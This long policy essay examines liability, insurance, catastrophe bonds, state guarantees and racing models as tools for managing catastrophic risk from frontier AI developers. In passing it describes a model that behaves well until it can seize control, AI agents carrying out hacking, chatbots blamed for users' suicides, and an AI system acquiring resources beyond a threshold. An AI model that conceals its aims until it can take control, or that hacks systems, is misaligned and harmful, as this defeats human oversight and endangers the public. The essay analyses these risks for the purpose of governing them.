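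If *q* is 10%, the expected charge is $100 million per release. Suppose $30 million of extra testing would halve *q*. With compensation alone, the testing would save the firm $5 million in expected damages, so it wouldn't pay for itself. Adding the punitive charge would raise the saving to $55 million, so the firm would do the testing. This calculation leaves out what the owners would lose in the catastrophe itself. If victims won only half their cases, the charge would have to be $2 billion to have the same effect.

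American courts are unlikely to adopt Weil's proposal on their own. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have no precedent for basing the amount on a disaster that did not happen. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's charge in this example is ten times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to adopt the proposal, but a statute would not necessarily remove the constitutional problem.

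Someone would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. At 1 in 1,000 the charge would be $10 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $100 million. Experts disagree widely even about the overall danger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of them said 25% or more. A jury would have little basis for choosing between expert witnesses who disagreed this much. Weil's best reply is that leaving the risk out amounts to estimating it at zero. Even an estimate ten times too low would double the firm's bill in the example. But overestimating the risk tenfold could keep a useful product off the market.

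A bigger worry is that firms would avoid learning about the danger. *Operational Agency* notes that plaintiffs can use a company's internal safety reports to prove what it knew. Under Weil's rule, a memo estimating the risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 could cost the company $9 billion, so its lawyers might well prefer that nobody run the test or write the memo. Ramakrishnan sees this as a defect of tort liability in general, and finds it disturbing because society depends on the developers themselves to discover these risks.

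*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives some support to rewarding openness. It reports a survey of 24 American experts, who assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026. The experts were not very optimistic about any of the measures, but they rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising. Their ratings partly reflect what they thought was politically feasible.

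The White House may have run into the same problem. On October 9 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports. By November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

A firm might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore base the charge partly on whether precautions against the small accidents also reduce the large risk. But some catastrophes might come without any near-misses. If a model behaved well until it was able to seize control, courts would have no earlier accident to charge for, and Weil accepts that the scheme would do little about such cases. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an economic model,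 in which making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can raise welfare, but regulation can do better against extreme risks when firms can direct research at those risks specifically.

### Making developers cover one another

Friedman proposes shared residual liability to make more money available to victims. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would jointly cover the rest, each according to its riskiness. He bases the idea on the state guaranty associations that cover claims when an insurance company fails.

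If one of five developers worth $1 trillion each caused a $20 trillion loss, it would pay $1 trillion and the others up to $4 trillion. Victims could then recover a quarter of their losses instead of a twentieth. Even that is optimistic, because the market value of all five would probably collapse after the disaster.

The effect on incentives before an accident could be larger. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing such a loss, the risk from its four rivals would add as much as about $40 billion to its expected costs. At present, a developer owes no damages for a rival's accident and might even benefit from losing a competitor. Under Friedman's scheme, it would have a reason to share safety research, press careless rivals to improve and pay for outside audits.

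But rivals that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, because an agreement to delay new models can protect the companies' profits from old ones as well as the public. The developers could also reduce their shared exposure to liability by lobbying to keep newcomers out. To monitor one another properly, they would need access to research that they currently keep secret, though a shared auditor could help.

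Friedman also considers whether firms would take more risks if others helped pay for the damage they caused. The simplest solution is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. That firm would lose everything either way, so its incentives would not change. Friedman worries that this rule could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, and suggests alternatives, such as treating the others' contributions as loans.

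The formula for dividing the bill looks weaker. Friedman suggests inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable internal values) and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a large developer that doubled its testing would still owe the same share. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable, and Friedman acknowledges that if they rarely do, the other developers have little to fear.

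### Bills and lawsuits in late 2026

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to bring AI systems under product liability law. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). State suits would help when harm is spread thinly over many people. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, whom the market protects least, to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

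After this year's hacking incidents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would add most to existing law where ordinary negligence suits fail. At Hawley's hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

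Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, as PYMNTS describes it, would give them immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if they publish key design specifications. The draft Great American AI Act, by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

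The boldest liability shield was proposed in Illinois. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill to protect developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, as long as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. No developer could pay for a $20 trillion catastrophe, so in that case the shield would remove a threat that is already weak. It would do more damage in catastrophes costing between $1 billion and about $1 trillion, where the largest developers could pay and liability might influence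 them.

Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* reports that the European Union dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm caused by the fault of AI developers, providers or users. Europeans will still have the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

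Private suits over chatbots are the first real test of ordinary liability in the United States. Ramakrishnan lists four in which the plaintiffs blame chatbots for suicides: Raine (filed in August 2025) and Shamblin (filed that November) against OpenAI, and Garcia and Montoya against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

These cases should be easier to win than a suit over a catastrophe. Many of the alleged victims are identifiable, the injuries include deaths, and saved conversations may show what the model told them. If courts reject even these claims, liability will probably do little to deter rarer and larger accidents. But winning them would not settle whether a developer owes anything to strangers when a criminal uses its model to attack them.

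### Whether following the rules should protect a firm

Legal scholars disagree about how central liability should be to AI governance. In a Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a useful but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem directly by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

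In a passage of the November essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that regulation should add to tort liability, not weaken or replace it, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". But he endorses liability only for firms that fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. That is close to existing negligence law and well short of what Weil and Ohm want. Dividing responsibility by fault could also leave victims with very little. If a jury assigned 90% of the blame for the hospital attack to criminals nobody could find, the developer might owe only a tenth of the damages.

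Historical precedent supports Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* argues that America eliminated or severely limited this kind of liability for earlier foundational technologies, though providers could still be sued for their own misconduct. An electricity company, for example, is not responsible for what a burglar does with a power drill. An AI developer differs if it can read a suspicious request and refuse it, but it has much less control once anyone can download the model.

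Shielding firms from liability when they follow the rules would also give them less reason to go beyond those rules. AI methods change within months, so a rule written in January may omit a precaution that every developer knows about by June. A shielded firm could skip that precaution without legal risk. For other safety regulations, American courts usually accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care but let a jury decide whether a careful firm would have done more.

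## Why catastrophic AI risk is largely uninsured

Almost nobody currently sells insurance against AI catastrophes. If insurers did, and charged careless developers higher premiums, those developers would pay for the danger every year, before any disaster happened, whereas a lawsuit costs them money only afterward.

### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bakeries, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that would cost $1 million. It can expect about 10 fires and $10 million in claims a year. In roughly 95 years out of 100 there will be between 4 and 16 fires, so if it collects $12 million a year in premiums, it needs only a modest reserve for bad years. This works because past fires show how likely a fire is, one bakery's fire doesn't start another's, and no fire can destroy more than the bakery is worth.

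Now suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once and costing each of them $1 million. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would have to keep about $1 billion available in return for $12 million a year in premiums.

Insurers also have no past losses from which to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, and the potential loss has no obvious maximum. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers the missing data less of an obstacle than it looks, because every new risk starts without any and testers can attack an AI model much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. The bigger difficulty is that models change so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

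*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI in 2025. Generative AI failed three parts outright and did poorly on five others. The reasons it failed included the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how clients use AI. The assessment dealt mainly with ordinary business uses, so catastrophic risk would presumably be even harder to insure.

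### How a premium could reward care

Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of insurance and has a 1% chance a year of an accident that would use all of it. The expected claim is $20 million a year, and the insurer might charge $30 million. If a $5 million annual audit would halve the chance of an accident, and the insurer halved the premium, the developer would save $10 million a year, so even a manager who planned to leave in three years would have a reason to pay for the audit.

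But if the insurer charges $30 million whatever the developer does, the audit saves the developer nothing on the insured loss. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

The judgment-proof model shows how much difference the pricing makes. Without insurance, the developer minimises *c(x) + p(x)·min(L, W)*. Suppose it buys cover of *K*, less than the total loss *L*, and the insurer observes its care and charges exactly the expected claim, *p(x)K*. The developer then minimises

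*c(x) + p(x)·[K + min(L − K, W)]*.

In a catastrophe too large for the firm and its insurer to pay for together, insurance raises the amount that influences the firm's care from *W* to *W + K*. For a start-up worth $5 billion with $20 billion of cover, that is a fivefold increase. For the hypothetical $1 trillion developer, it is 2%. If the premium is fixed, the amount stays at *W*, so the developer takes no more care against a catastrophe than it did uninsured. It also stops taking care to prevent accidents that the policy covers in full.

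So insurance cannot do much to influence the richest developers by increasing what they stand to lose. Insurers would have to influence them in other ways, such as by inspecting them, refusing to cover those that skip tests, or charging premiums that reflect a danger their managers prefer not to think about.

### What insurers cover now

Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. They also limit the total payment for all claims that arise from the same error. If a company with a $5 million limit suffers one data breach and its customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

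Since 2025, insurers have also been preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation of AI use would be enough to exclude a claim. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

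Insurers may not use all these exclusions. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. Many older policies don't mention AI and may cover it by default, and specialist insurers now sell explicit AI cover, though only up to $25–50 million per client. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a proper market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Their prediction could hold for chatbot errors and copyright claims but not for catastrophes.

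Frontier AI developers have little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

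| Cover, capital or loss | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | $300 million | CSIS |
| Worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack | $10 billion | Trout |
| Most commercial cover that one company could buy | $20 billion | *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* |
| Insured losses from the September 11 attacks, in 2001 dollars | $32.5 billion | *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* |
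| Surplus capital of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* |
| Cost of Covid-19 to the United States | $16 trillion | Trout |

The $20 trillion catastrophe described earlier would cost a thousand times as much as the largest insurance coverage available. The insurers' $1.1 trillion must also cover claims on the country's houses, cars and factories.

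A smaller disaster could still make insurers withdraw. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards they excluded it or raised their prices, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without insurance, and in 2002 Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance.

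### The nuclear precedent

American utilities faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The Act required operators to carry insurance, concentrated liability on them and capped the total liability. Insurers pooled their money in an association, American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company had to cover an accident alone.

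The money now comes in two layers. Each large nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes a shared pool up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide a little over $16 billion. The pool replaced the original Act's $500 million federal guarantee. Friedman's plan for AI developers to cover one another closely resembles this pool.

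The Act commits Congress only to consider further compensation, although CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers. The operators owe nothing above the cap. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay for damage above it. Defenders answer that victims benefit in return, because operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident and the pool pays more reliably than a bankrupt utility would. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, and such an accident did $60 billion of damage above the cap on average, the subsidy would be $600,000 per reactor per year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about the same amount in 2008. If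 the accident were ten times as likely, the subsidy would be $6 million.

The Act's liability cap would be its most dangerous part to copy for AI. A utility might go bankrupt well before paying $16 billion, so the cap protects it from bills it could not have paid anyway. But the hypothetical $1 trillion developer could pay far more, and a $16 billion cap would remove over 98% of what it stands to lose.

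The insurers did better at pricing the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that a retrospective study in 1992 found the insurers' estimate was closer. The insurers had almost no accident data, but the technology was fairly stable and their engineers could inspect the plants.

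### Whether insurers make industries safer

The evidence from other industries that insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout credits insurers with part of a 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the century. But machines, roads and medicine improved in the same decades. Making employers liable would probably have reduced injuries even without insurers.

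Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers may also have helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout adds that insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

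Cyber insurance was still profitable. In 2017, despite two large worldwide attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. They could predict market-wide losses well enough to make money, even if they did little to make each client safer. More recently, they have begun scanning clients' systems continuously and requiring basic protections.

A single insurer has more reason to invest in safety than several competing ones, because it keeps more of the savings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites empirical studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. An insurer that covered all five developers in the earlier example would fund the $300 million safety method that no developer would pay for alone.

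Insurers also have to think of a danger before they can price it. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. An AI catastrophe could take a form that nobody has modelled.

### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. The effect would depend on how the requirement was designed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that a broad requirement with a limit of about $100 million would mostly change how everyday accidents are insured. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and are unlikely to challenge it.

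Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that is not a captive. Insurers say they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. They probably wouldn't sell more than about $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could force insurers into a joint pool like the nuclear one.

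At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company could easily afford that, so the price alone would hardly slow it down. The better argument for the plan is that it would create an outside body with money at risk, access to every leading developer and the power to refuse cover, without which a developer could not legally operate.

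CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. There are few reactors, and a nuclear accident happens in one known place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This is a serious obstacle to insuring everyone who uses AI. It is a smaller obstacle for Trout's plan, which would insure only the developers, because there are fewer developers than reactors.

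A mutual's independence is more doubtful. Trout argues that no single developer would control its board, but if all its owners wanted to release models quickly, they could still agree on lax standards. Negligence law would make this worse, because low standards across the industry would keep claims down. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. Private inspections could also give legislators an excuse not to build up the government's own expertise.

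### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more capital than insurers, and some already take on hurricane and earthquake risk through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and developers would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the entity would use the money to compensate victims, and the investors would lose it. Because the money would be set aside in advance, victims would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

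The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want a further four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk. Developers would therefore pay 10–14% of the bonds' value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million. The market might grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

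Developers rated safer by an independent index of their practices would pay less, but the difference is too small to influence them much. Each developer's share of a $500 million fund would be $100 million. Even if a careful company paid 10% of that a year and a careless one paid 14%, the careful company would save only $4 million a year, which wouldn't cover much testing, let alone the $5 billion precaution.

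An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors would lose on their catastrophe bonds and their other holdings together. Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes don't drag down their other holdings. AI Frontiers suggests that investors in AI bonds could hedge by betting against technology shares.

Deciding when the bonds pay out would be harder. Waiting for a court to assign blame could take years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but a disaster might happen without setting it off. Paying out when losses across the industry passed a threshold would avoid arguments about whose model caused them, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

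### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure large disasters informally. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

If the owners of the $1 trillion developer expect a 50% chance of a bailout that would save their shares, their expected loss in a catastrophe falls from $1 trillion to $500 billion. The $5 billion precaution is then worth $500 million to them instead of $1 billion. A bailout can be less generous to shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80% of the company. But lenders and suppliers can still get their money back in such a rescue, so they have little reason to press for caution beforehand.

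Trout proposes making developers pay for the guarantee. Anyone training a model above a certain size would owe the government a fee based on the chance of a disaster and the damage it would do. For a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $20 trillion loss, the full expected cost would be $2 billion. At the 1% risk assumed earlier, the $5 billion precaution would save the developer $20 billion in fees, so it would then be worth buying.

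The fee is in effect a tax on risk, so it could discourage a developer from risking human extinction, even though no government would be left to compensate anyone. Private insurance and catastrophe bonds cannot do this, because both depend on somebody having the money to pay afterwards.

Trout would estimate the chances of a disaster by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely will tend to think that others underestimate how many people agree, and so expects to earn most by answering honestly. This works only if most other people answer honestly too.

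The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gave $100 million, the project would get $100 million and no public money. If four developers gave $25 million each, it would get $400 million, of which the government would pay $300 million. Developers would have an incentive to split their donations among front organisations, so the scheme would need policing.

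Honest experts can still be wrong, and the fee would depend as heavily on their guesses as Weil's punitive charge would. If one group put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and another at 1%, the fee would be $2 billion or $200 billion. The higher fee would probably stop the training run. Trout would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. This removes one reason to lie but gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

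Governments have priced this kind of risk poorly in the past. For its nuclear guarantee, the United States charged each plant a fee proportional to its maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely.

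## How competition sets the pace and lowers safety effort

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm it might do to outsiders could lose customers to a rival that tested less. Economists and AI researchers who have modeled this pressure mostly agree that it leads to racing, in which firms develop faster than they would if they decided together. They disagree about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous and whether firms should know how far along their rivals are.

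### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the AI first, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

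A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost the race would have an enmity close to 1, while a pension fund with shares in every developer would be much closer to 0.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it was going to win anyway, it has just made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance at

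*s = μ/(en)*,

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams join the race and as enmity rises. It improves when *μ* is large, because cutting corners then gains a team little compared with being good at building AI.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, where dropping every precaution helps a competitor as much as a capability gain of half the full range.

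| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, making everyone's capability public makes the race much more dangerous. The leader then chooses a safety level of *Δ/e* (again up to a maximum of 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. To draw level, the runner-up would have to drop all its precautions and make disaster certain, so it lets the leader win. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. Teams without this information can't see a close rival, and they expect that a small cut in safety will rarely change the winner.

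Lowering enmity (*e*) to 0.5 cuts the two-team risks from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The one exception occurs when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

This race is very simplified, since it happens only once and teams choose only their level of caution. A laboratory experiment gives some evidence that people do react to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, the players were in a game and did not have the lawyers and customers that a real company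 has.

### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on how the winner is determined. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so a small cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so the one behind still has some chance of winning. Learning a rival's position then leads states to cut safety sharply if they are close, but eases the pressure to do so if they are far apart. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

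Secrecy made the race to build the atomic bomb worse, because the Americans did not know that the German project was much weaker than they feared. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason to avoid secrecy, since firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their most capable models.

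Firms can also learn about a rival's progress from its safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps others defend themselves. But advanced labs make such discoveries more often, so the warning also suggests that the lab is ahead. A rival that thinks it can still catch up may then speed up its own research. An advanced lab has the most to lose from that, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced lab.

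In this model, paying labs to report dangers leads to more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A confidential channel alongside the public one reduces this reaction. Ding also finds that when labs warn only to get a danger fixed, their warnings lower the risk of an accident, even after counting the faster race. This is because a lab that also faces the danger wouldn't warn if it expected the warning to do more harm than good.

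There is a little evidence that news of progress speeds up rivals. By OpenAI's account, which Ding cites, the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That contest, however, was for mathematical prestige. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme for giving security specialists access to its models, but that programme had existed since February, and the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

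### What a month of delay is worth

Armstrong and his co-authors explain why teams cut corners but don't estimate how many months competition takes off development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety research.

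Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later AI model less dangerous, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to each risky one. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add to that exposure, and no lab in this theoretical model would want it.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup> (here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*:

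*V = H′(x)/τ(x)*.

Here *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, *H′(x)* is the hazard that a little more research adds, and *τ(x)* is the number of months it saves. A *V* of 1% means that another month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01, which reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the baseline, *V* is high when labs are racing and falls as they slow down, so they keep slowing until another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

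Under a common rule, one limit that binds every lab at once, the labs accept another month of delay if

*V ≥ r*.

If all the labs slow down together, the only cost to them is that profits arrive later. They discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. The prize for commercial leadership doesn't matter, because one of the labs will win it whatever pace they all keep.

A lab that delays alone also loses ground in the contest for that prize. Let *N* be the number of labs and *π* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The rest is what they would be worth without winning. The sensitivity *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival. Delaying alone for a month costs a lab *r* in later profits and *κ(N − 1)π/N* in worse odds. In return its own systems become less dangerous, which protects every lab equally, because a catastrophe at one would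 ruin them all. But the lab counts only its own share of that benefit, *V/N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing lab:

*V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π*.

The baseline has three labs, with *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. At these values, a lab with a year's lead over two level rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that cuts the hazard by less than 8.3%, while the same three labs under a common rule would accept one that cut it by 0.25%.

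| Three labs | Required *V*, per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

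The common rule here sets the pace that would earn the labs the most and gives no weight to anyone else. If the model is right, competition makes labs go almost four times as fast as their own shareholders would want.

### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They rest on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs from a worked example in the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes American rules for limiting how soon AI reaches given levels of capability. The effectiveness of safety research comes from the same example, in which strict government limits on risk cut the 75% to 40%.

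Gan also chose the racing speed. The model takes as an input, not a prediction, that labs put half their computing power into research. Gan then calculated how sensitive the contest would have to be to produce that figure, which gives a *κ* of 0.075. So the 8.3% shows how strong competition must be if labs race this hard and the danger is this large, and doesn't measure actual competition between OpenAI and Google.

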